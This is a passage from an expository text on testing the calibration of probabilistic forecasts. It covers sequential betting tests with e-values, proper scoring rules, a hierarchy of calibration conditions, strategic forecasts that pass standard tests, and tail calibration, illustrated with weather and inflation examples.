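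Whether this counts as a false rejection depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to check whether users can rely on the forecasts as issued, estimation errors count against the forecasts and need no correction. Testing whether the model is right for some value of its parameters requires critical values that allow for estimation, and the correction depends on how the forecaster estimates the parameters. *Momentum Informed Inflation-at-Risk* (2024) applies Rossi and Sekhposyan's test, which draws a confidence band around the diagonal of a cumulative PIT plot. The band assumes an estimation window of fixed length, but the inflation forecasts used a growing window, so the band was only a rough guide. The cumulative PITs of all the one-quarter-ahead forecasts fell outside the band at the lower quantiles.

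### Betting against the forecaster

All these tests require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance. But weather services and central banks check their forecasts continually, and repeating a test as data come in gives more chances to reject by accident. A test of the average at the 5% level, repeated ten times at equal intervals as the sample grows, rejects valid forecasts at least once about 19% of the time.

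Dawid and Vovk describe an alternative in which a gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at odds the forecaster considers fair, without ever risking debt. If the forecasts are good, she should not become rich. For continuous forecasts, she can bet on the PIT value u. Before each outcome, she chooses a density b on the interval from 0 to 1, and after the outcome her capital is multiplied by b(u). Any density averages 1 over the interval, so if u is uniform she neither gains nor loses on average.

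Suppose she suspects that the forecasts are too narrow and always bets with

b(u) = 1/2 + 6(u − 1/2)².

This density equals 2 at the ends of the interval and 1/2 in the middle. A PIT value of 0.05 or 0.95 multiplies her capital by 1.715, and a value of 0.5 halves it. Five values of 0.05 or 0.95 in a row raise her capital from 1 to 14.8, and a sixth raises it to about 25. If the PIT values have density b, her capital typically grows by about 10% per forecast and takes around 30 forecasts to reach 20. If they are uniform, it typically shrinks by about 9% per forecast.

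The analyst can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20. To see why, let the gambler stop betting at that moment and keep her money. If the PIT values are independent and uniform, every bet is fair, so her expected capital after n forecasts is still 1. She has at least 20 if she has stopped, and never less than 0, so

1 ≥ 20·P(capital reaches 20 within n forecasts).

The probability is therefore at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is also at most 1/20, and the analyst can check it after every outcome and stop whenever she likes. The same argument gives a bound of 1/c for any level c. Dawid and Vovk suggest measuring mismatch by 1 divided by the highest capital reached, and the analyst can read this number as a p-value.

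A gambler who had chosen this bet in advance, averaging b within each of the ten bins, would have turned £1 into about £100,000 on the 200 winter outcomes. She would then have lost almost all of it on the 200 summer outcomes, for which the forecasts were too wide. The histogram for the whole year is flat, but the analyst could already have rejected calibration during the winter.

### Learning how to bet

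A gambler who bets on the wrong kind of error loses money even when the forecasts are bad. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2023) therefore have her fit a beta distribution to all earlier PIT values before each outcome and use its density as her next bet. She places no bets on the first ten outcomes. Beta densities can slope up or down, or be hump-shaped or U-shaped, so they cover the usual effects of forecasts that are biased, too wide or too narrow. With more data, she can use a kernel density estimate, which can take any shape. Arnold and colleagues call her capital an "e-value", the general term for a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

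Their definition of calibration for forecasts h steps ahead requires each PIT value to be uniform given the PIT values from at least h steps earlier. For h = 1, this makes the values independent, but for longer lead times, values less than h steps apart may depend on each other. The method uses h gamblers who take turns betting. With forecasts three days ahead, one bets on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, another on days 2, 5 and 8, and a third on days 3, 6 and 9. Each gambler learns the result of one bet before placing the next.

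The gamblers' average capital is a valid e-value on any date fixed in advance. But the analyst can't just stop when the average reaches 20, because recent outcomes may have made some of the open bets favourable. Arnold and colleagues solve this by averaging the highest capital each gambler has reached and raising the threshold for a 5% test from 20 to 20·e·ln(h), where e ≈ 2.718 and h is the number of steps ahead being forecast. The threshold is about 38 for two steps ahead, 60 for three and 135 for twelve.

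In their simulations, the outcomes came from N(0, 1) and the forecasts were N(ε, 1 + δ), with ε and δ each between −0.5 and 0.5. They ran 5,000 repetitions with 360 forecasts each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better than the betting tests at detecting bias but worse at detecting errors in spread. Beta bets generally had more power than kernel bets, but the difference shrank in larger samples. The betting tests were competitive only because they could reject at any time during the 360 forecasts. They rejected less often than the classical tests when they used only the final capital.

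Arnold and colleagues also tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation made 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead for 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from a 50-member ensemble and were statistically corrected. Each station had between 1,855 and 1,896 days of test data from 2009 to March 2014. The gamblers used kernel bets and observed the first 366 days without betting.

The 24-hour wind forecasts at Schwerin were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction around the end of 2011. The PIT histogram for the whole period still looks close to uniform. At the end of 2011 the gambler's capital was above 10 million, which corresponds to a p-value below 10⁻⁷, but she kept betting on the old bias and finished with capital near zero. A fall in capital can therefore mean that the type of error has changed rather than that the forecasts have improved.

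On the island of Heligoland, the capital for the 24-hour temperature forecasts grew mainly in the first half of each year, when temperatures were often higher than predicted. The statistical correction used separate parameters for April to September and October to March, so it could not remove a bias that ran from January to June.

### Tests from 2026

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied the method to several forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. For the United States and the euro area, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected no miscalibration in the one-month forecasts of a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors.

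| One-month forecasts | Months | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Order of the highest capital | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 470 | 0.97 | 10⁴ | Too wide in the 1990s, too narrow in the early 2000s |
| Euro area | about 175 | 0.815 | 10⁷ | Too narrow in 2022 and 2023 |

At longer lead times, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test sometimes gave stronger apparent evidence against calibration than the betting test. For US forecasts that assumed no change in inflation, its p-values were between 0.001 and 0.005, while the betting test lost power. These p-values overstate the evidence, however, because they assume independence. The betting test also has little data at long lead times. With about 175 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, each of the twelve gamblers sees only about 14 outcomes.

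Someone who already knows that a model is slightly miscalibrated may only want to know when it gets worse. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests whether the distribution of the PIT values changes, whatever its shape. The method ranks each new value among all the earlier ones. As long as the distribution stays the same, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler can test for a change by betting that the ranks are not equally likely.

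Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and then spread. Another method, ADWIN, was faster in all three settings and raised fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring. Farran's method also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and it can be slow to detect a change after a long stable period.

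Pooling PIT values can hide errors that depend on known circumstances. *Bet on Features* (2026) lets the gambler use these circumstances when she bets on whether outcomes fall below a stated quantile. If the 90% quantile is too low on windy days and too high on calm ones, she can bet in opposite directions on windy and calm days. If the test rejects calibration given one feature, such as wind, it also rejects the stronger claim that the quantile is calibrated given all the features.

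*Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) gives a fixed-sample test for quantile errors that depend on the forecast. The analyst sorts the cases by the stated p-quantile, scores each case 1 − p if the outcome was at or below that quantile and −p otherwise, and keeps a running total of the scores in that order. The test rejects at the 5% level if the largest absolute value of the running total exceeds about 2.24·√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of cases. This critical value holds only for one-step-ahead forecasts.

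### Choosing a test

| Situation | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One evaluation on a fixed date, one step ahead | Kolmogorov–Smirnov for bias, Berkowitz for spread, correlograms for dependence |
| One evaluation on a fixed date, several steps ahead | Knüppel's test, or every h-th value if a long record is available |
| Continuous monitoring, one step ahead | Beta bets, or kernel bets with a thousand cases or more |
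| Continuous monitoring, several steps ahead | One gambler for each step, with the higher threshold |
| Continuous monitoring for a change in calibration | Farran's test |

With only a few dozen cases, a test can at best detect large errors. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals miss the outcome 20% of the time, twice as often as they should. With 20 independent forecasts, a test at the 5% level rejects calibration only if there are at least five misses, and the chance of fewer than five is 63%. With 100 independent forecasts, the test requires at least 16 misses, and the chance of fewer is only 13%. Overlapping forecasts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In the example of forecasts 12 months ahead, ten years of monthly forecasts determine the average of z about as precisely as ten independent values would.

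In a small sample, a confidence interval for the coverage is more informative than a test result. If 3 of 20 outcomes fall outside their 90% prediction intervals, the test does not reject the nominal 10% miss rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 3% to 38%.

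## What a forecaster can get wrong and still pass

Some errors go undetected only because the sample is small. Others cancel when the cases are pooled, so an analyst can't detect them by collecting more PIT values. Gneiting and colleagues showed this in 2007 by simulating four forecasters, only one of whom used all the available information correctly.

### Four flat histograms

In each of 10,000 independent rounds, nature draws a number μ from N(0, 1) and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). In weather forecasting, μ would stand for everything anyone could know about the current state of the atmosphere.

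| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of the central 50% interval | Coverage of the central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 51.2% | 90.0% |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) every time | 51.3% | 90.7% |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where a coin toss sets τ to 1 or −1 | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.3²), each with probability 1/3 | 50.9% | 89.5% |

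All four PIT histograms look flat with 20 bins.

The climatological forecaster ignores current information and always issues the true overall distribution of the outcome, here N(0, 2), so his PIT is uniform.

For the unfocused forecaster, measure everything relative to μ. When τ = 1, his distribution function at a distance x above μ is

A(x) = ½·Φ(x) + ½·Φ(x − 1).

When τ = −1, it is ½·Φ(x) + ½·Φ(x + 1), which equals A(x + 1). If his p-quantile is at x in the first case, it is therefore at x − 1 in the second. The outcome itself is N(0, 1) relative to μ, so the average coverage of the p-quantile is

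½·Φ(x) + ½·Φ(x − 1) = A(x) = p.

The unfocused forecaster's PIT is exactly uniform, although none of his forecasts is the true distribution given μ. The outcome falls below his median 69% of the time when τ = 1 and 31% of the time when τ = −1.

Hamill's forecaster, based on an example from 2001, is like a senior meteorologist who hands each day's forecast to one of three students. One student forecasts too high, one too low and one too wide a distribution. The coverage of the p-quantile, with z = Φ⁻¹(p), is

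⅓·[Φ(z − ½) + Φ(z + ½) + Φ(1.3z)].

This differs from p by at most 0.0032. With 10,000 cases, the 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is 0.0136, more than four times as large. It falls to 0.0032 only at about 180,000 cases.

Testing for independence doesn't rule out the climatological or unfocused forecaster either. The rounds are independent, and each PIT value depends only on its own round, so both forecasters' PIT values are independent as well as uniform. *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* (Taylor, 2020) reports Mitchell and Wallis's objection that such data bear little resemblance to the time series people usually forecast.

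The objection applies to the climatological forecaster, whose PIT values would be dependent if μ persisted from day to day, but not to the unfocused forecaster. In *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Tsyplakov (2013) considers a series in which each outcome depends on the previous two. An unfocused forecaster who knows this dependence and tosses a new coin each day still has independent and uniform PIT values.

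### Scoring rules

We can separate the four forecasters by measuring their sharpness or by using a scoring rule, which gives each forecast F a penalty s(F, y) once the outcome y is known. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. A forecaster who wants a low score then has no reason to report anything other than what he believes.

Suppose a user always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. Tsyplakov points out that the user's loss is then a proper score, because acting on the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss.

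The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome. A single outcome where the density is close to zero can dominate the average score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), used earlier to compare wind forecasts, is more robust to such outcomes and has the same units as the outcome.

The CRPS is proper because of what happens at each threshold t. If the outcome has distribution function G, the expected squared difference between F(t) and the indicator of Y ≤ t is

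G(t)·(1 − G(t)) + (F(t) − G(t))².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when F(t) = G(t). Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS, so the true distribution minimises it.

An equivalent formula makes the expected scores easy to calculate. If X and X′ are independent draws from F, the CRPS is

E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|.

When F is the true distribution, the outcome is another draw from it, so the expected CRPS is ½·E|X − X′|. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this equals σ/√π. The ideal forecaster has σ = 1 and an expected CRPS of 1/√π ≈ 0.56. The climatological forecaster, whose distribution is correct for someone who does not know μ, has σ = √2 and an expected CRPS of √2/√π ≈ 0.80. The simulated averages were close to these values.

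| Forecaster | Average width of the central 90% interval | Average logarithmic score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Here width and both scores give the same ranking, but width alone can mislead. In the earlier example with changeable and settled days, a rival with uniform PIT values was sharper than the ideal forecaster. The CRPS correctly ranks the ideal forecaster first, with an expected value of 1.41 degrees against 1.44 for the rival.

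As shown earlier, no auto-calibrated forecaster has a smaller average variance than the ideal one. Tsyplakov proves a similar result for every proper score, with sharpness measured by that score. An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected score equals the score it would get on average if each outcome were drawn from its own forecast. For the CRPS, this is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which depends only on the forecast's spread. Ranking auto-calibrated forecasters by expected score is therefore the same as ranking them by sharpness. The ideal forecaster has the best expected score among all forecasters with the same information, so it is also the sharpest of those that are auto-calibrated.

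For other forecasters, the expected penalty has two parts. The first is the penalty they would still incur if they replaced each forecast with the true distribution of the outcome given that forecast. The second is the extra penalty from using their original forecasts instead. Gneiting and Resin split scores further, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones.

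Applied to the means of the forecasts in the simulation and their squared errors, the split gives:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Climatological | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unfocused | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2 |

The climatological forecaster makes no calibration error at all. His score is poor because his forecasts never distinguish one day from another.

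Scores need enough data too. In Tsyplakov's time series, the ideal forecaster had the best average logarithmic score among six forecasters in only 66.5% of simulations with 150 outcomes, but in 98.6% of those with 1,500. Scores only compare forecasters, so they can't show whether the best one is calibrated.

### Stronger forms of calibration

Someone who receives the unfocused forecasts can find the error without seeing μ or the coin. Each forecast is a mixture of two normal distributions whose centres are one unit apart. Values of μ near zero are more common, so the component centred closer to zero is more likely to be the true distribution. When the stated median is 1, the components are centred at 0.5 and 1.5, and the lower one is the true distribution 73% of the time. The outcome therefore falls below the stated median 59% of the time, compared with 41% when the stated median is −1.

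The quantiles of the unfocused forecasts are therefore correct on average, but not conditional on their stated values. Resin and colleagues arrange several conditions of this kind in a hierarchy. The table leaves out the double PIT condition, and the quantile conditions are stated for continuous forecasts.

| Condition | Requirement | Conditions it directly implies |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Given the whole forecast, the outcome follows it | All the others |
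| Isotonic calibration | A relaxed form of auto-calibration | Threshold and quantile calibration |
| Conditional exceedance calibration | Given the stated p-quantile, the PIT is at most p with probability p | Quantile calibration, calibration in probability |
| Quantile calibration | Given the stated p-quantile, the outcome is at or below it with probability p | Average quantile coverage |
| Threshold calibration | Given the stated probability of an outcome at or below t, that event has the stated probability | Marginal calibration |
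| Calibration in probability | The PIT is uniform | Average quantile coverage |
| Marginal calibration | The average forecast equals the overall distribution of outcomes | None |

Each requirement must hold for every p or t. If the forecasts have jumps, the quantile conditions become pairs of inequalities like those given earlier for count forecasts. Arnold and Ziegel introduced isotonic calibration in 2025 because auto-calibration is hard to check. Informally, isotonic calibration allows departures from auto-calibration where the true conditional distributions behave counterintuitively.

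The differences between threshold, quantile and conditional exceedance calibration matter mainly for discrete outcomes. Resin and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which the forecaster is threshold calibrated, but the outcome is at or below the stated median only 46% of the time. Gneiting and Resin prove that quantile calibration and conditional exceedance calibration are equivalent when the forecast distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing on the same interval. If there are also only countably many different forecasts, threshold calibration is equivalent to both, and all three imply calibration in probability and marginal calibration.

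### Three wrong probabilities that pass almost every check

An example adapted from Gneiting and Resin shows how much stronger auto-calibration is than the other kinds of calibration. Each day is dry, showery or wet, and the forecaster issues each of three forecasts a third of the time.

| | Dry | Showery | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Actual frequencies after it | 50% | 10% | 40% |
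| Second forecast | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Actual frequencies after it | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third forecast | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Actual frequencies after it | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Marginal calibration holds because each kind of weather has an average forecast probability of one third and occurs on a third of all days.

To check threshold calibration, we order the outcomes from dry to wet. The forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 50% in the first forecast, which is correct. He gives it 25% in the second and third, and it follows them 10% and 40% of the time, which averages 25%. He gives "dry or showery" a probability of 75% in the first two forecasts, and the actual frequencies of 60% and 90% average 75%. In the third he gives it 50%, which is correct. Each threshold probability therefore matches how often the event occurs on the days when he states that probability.

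The randomised PIT is uniform as well. Its densities over the four quarters of the range are:

| | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| After the second forecast | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| After the third forecast | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts even satisfy conditional exceedance calibration, and therefore quantile calibration. Yet showers occur on 10% of the days when their stated probability is 25%, and on 80% of the days when it is 50%. Threshold checks don't detect this because they only use probabilities accumulated from one end of the scale. Resin and colleagues note that swapping the labels of the second and third categories makes the forecasts fail both threshold calibration and calibration in probability. An analyst who cares about a middle range, such as moderate rain,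 should therefore check the stated probability of that range directly.

The example also confirmed Gneiting and Ranjan's conjecture that a forecast with more than two possible outcomes can satisfy the 2007 conditions of marginal calibration and calibration in probability without being auto-calibrated.

### Checking the stronger conditions

For yes-or-no events, an analyst can check auto-calibration with a single reliability diagram, which plots how often the event happened against its stated probability. For temperatures, she would have to compare outcomes across days with exactly the same predictive distribution, and most forecasters rarely issue the same distribution twice. Grouping similar forecasts helps only a little. Sorting the 5,136 wind forecasts from the Stateline study into ten groups by mean and ten by spread would leave an average of about 51 cases per cell, and would test calibration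 only with respect to those two features.

Threshold and quantile calibration are easier to check because they condition on one number at a time, but they require a separate diagram for each threshold or quantile level. Gneiting and Resin avoid choosing bins for these diagrams by sorting the cases by forecast value and fitting a curve that never decreases. Where the outcomes would make the curve fall, the method merges neighbouring cases until the curve no longer falls.

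An easier check looks for correlation between the PIT and some feature of the forecast. An auto-calibrated forecast has no such correlation. Tsyplakov tests whether the z values from Berkowitz's test are uncorrelated with the forecast mean. At the 5% level, this test rejected the unfocused forecasts in 99.8% of the simulated series of 150 outcomes, and the ideal forecasts in 4.5%. The predictable part of each series varied little, so a high forecast mean usually meant that the coin flip had raised the unfocused forecast.

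Such a test detects only errors related to the chosen feature. In Hamill's example, grouping the forecasts by stated spread would also reveal errors, because the central 90% intervals cover about 86% of outcomes when the stated standard deviation is 1 and 97% when it is 1.3.

### Forecasts designed to pass

The unfocused forecaster at least knows μ, but Taylor shows that a forecaster can pass the usual tests knowing only a rough range for the outcome. Each day, the forecaster draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then puts probability u on a value far below any possible outcome and 1 − u on a value far above.

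Suppose a forecaster ignores the weather and, each day, independently draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. He then forecasts a temperature of −200 °C with probability u and 200 °C with probability 1 − u. If u = 0.3, he gives a 30% chance of −200 °C and a 70% chance of 200 °C. Any real temperature falls between these values, so his distribution function at the outcome, called the probability integral transform (PIT), is 0.3. His PIT always equals the number he drew, so his PIT values are independent and uniform whatever the weather. Tests of the PIT values correctly accept these forecasts, because they are calibrated in probability.

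Engle and Manganelli described a similar trick for single quantiles in 2004. A forecaster can pass a check of his 5% quantile by stating an impossibly high value on a random 5% of days and an impossibly low value on the rest.

Taylor compared the strategy with three honest methods on 10,000 simulated series. Each outcome was 0.9 times the previous one plus an N(0, 1) disturbance. The methods used the latest 100 outcomes for estimation, and the tests used 100 forecasts. To avoid PIT values of exactly 0 or 1, the strategic forecaster replaced his two points with very narrow normal distributions. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level.

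| Method | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Berkowitz | Berkowitz with forecast median | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional distribution | 3.4% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 0.56 |
| Fitted autoregressive model | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 0.57 |
| Overall distribution of past outcomes | 62.8% | 100% | 100% | 1.29 |
| Strategic forecast | 3.7% | 5.2% | 100% | 13.70 |

When the model was fitted to only ten outcomes, Berkowitz's test rejected it in 96.4% of the series and rejected the strategic forecasts in 5.2%. Anyone who relied on that test alone would choose the meaningless strategic forecasts over a usable model.

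Taylor's remedy is to add the forecast median to the regression in Berkowitz's test:

zₜ = c + ρzₜ₋₁ + βmₜ + εₜ,

where mₜ is the median of the forecast for day t. For an auto-calibrated forecast, β is zero. The strategic forecaster's median is the high value when u is below 0.5 and the low value when u is above it, so his z values are strongly related to his medians. The forecast mean would be a worse choice than the median, because the forecaster can choose his two extreme values so that their weighted mean matches an accurate point forecast.

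The augmented test needs a reasonably large sample. With only ten forecasts, it rejected the true distribution in 31.6% of these series, and in 64.5% when the coefficient was 0.5 instead of 0.9. Taylor also does not claim that the test is impossible to get around.

A histogram of the forecasts themselves or an average CRPS would reveal the strategy immediately. But Taylor argues that the problem still matters in practice, since organisers of forecasting competitions can't inspect every method by eye, and some studies report only calibration tests. A forecaster can also use less extreme values, which improves his CRPS considerably but makes his test results slightly worse.

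### Extreme outcomes

A flat PIT histogram is weak evidence that a forecaster gets the probabilities of extreme floods right. In a ten-bin histogram, the last bin contains every outcome above the forecast's 90% quantile, whether the river rose slightly above it or burst its banks. Forecasts can have the wrong tails even when their PIT values are exactly uniform, so more data won't always fix this.

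Suppose temperatures are uniformly distributed between 20 and 30 °C. A forecaster spreads half of his probability evenly over this range. He tosses a coin to decide whether to spread the other half over 10 to 20 °C or over 30 to 40 °C. His PIT values are uniform between 0.5 and 1 in the first case and between 0 and 0.5 in the second, so the pooled values are uniform between 0 and 1. But his stated probability of a temperature above 29 °C is 5% in the first case and 55% in the second, which averages to 30%. Temperatures actually exceed 29 °C 10% of the time.

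This example is adapted from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, which proposes a separate condition for extremes. Choose a high threshold t. The condition has two parts, both of which must hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome:

- Occurrence: the frequency of outcomes above t, divided by the average stated probability of exceeding t, approaches 1.
- Severity: among the outcomes above t, the values of (F(Y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) become uniform between 0 and 1.

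The expression in the second part is the PIT for the forecast distribution of outcomes above t. In practice, an analyst picks a few high thresholds, compares the number of outcomes above each one with the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, and plots these PIT values.

Neither part is enough alone. A forecaster could state the right average probability of exceeding every threshold without knowing which days have more variable outcomes. Very high outcomes come mostly from those days, and they exceed the threshold by much more than his forecasts imply.

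Auto-calibration implies tail calibration, but calibration in probability neither implies tail calibration nor follows from it. Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail either. Roughly, a forecast can match the true distribution up to a high threshold and differ only beyond it, and raising the threshold makes the difference in expected score as small as one likes.

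*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* applies the condition to one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, with 81,548 cases from 2017 and 2018. It compares two statistical corrections of a 51-member ensemble, one using the logistic distribution and the other using the generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. Both were much better calibrated overall than the original ensemble. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, however, of the two, only the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated. Their average CRPS was about 1% better, so someone choosing by CRPS would have picked the forecasts with the worse-calibrated tails.

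Even this large data set contains only about 400 cases above 15 millimetres, roughly the 99.5% quantile of past precipitation. The threshold is therefore a compromise between studying true extremes and having enough cases. The climatological forecaster also passes the tail check, because his distribution is correct for someone without further information.

### The case for the weaker property

Calibration in probability guarantees less than the stronger conditions, but it is still useful because it ensures that every quantile has the correct coverage on average. A grid operator who always holds enough reserve to meet demand up to the stated 90% quantile will run short in 10% of hours, even if the forecaster makes offsetting errors on individual days.

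Checking coverage over all cases also requires much less data than checking quantile calibration. With 200 independent cases, the standard error of the median's coverage is 3.5 percentage points. If an analyst splits those cases into ten groups by stated median to check quantile calibration, the standard error in each group is 11 points, so only large conditional errors would be visible.

If the cases are exchangeable, a forecaster can use a split-conformal method to guarantee in advance that the forecasts will be calibrated in probability. The comparable guarantee for auto-calibration applies only to a band of possible distributions.

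Whether average coverage is enough depends on how the cost of a miss varies. In the example with changeable and settled days, the central 90% intervals of both the ideal forecaster and the sharper rival miss 10% of outcomes overall. If every miss costs £1,000, the average cost is £100 a day with either forecaster. But the rival's intervals miss 19% of outcomes on changeable days and 1% on settled days. If a miss costs £10,000 on changeable days and £1,000 on settled ones, the average cost is about £960 a day with the rival's forecasts and £550 with the ideal ones.
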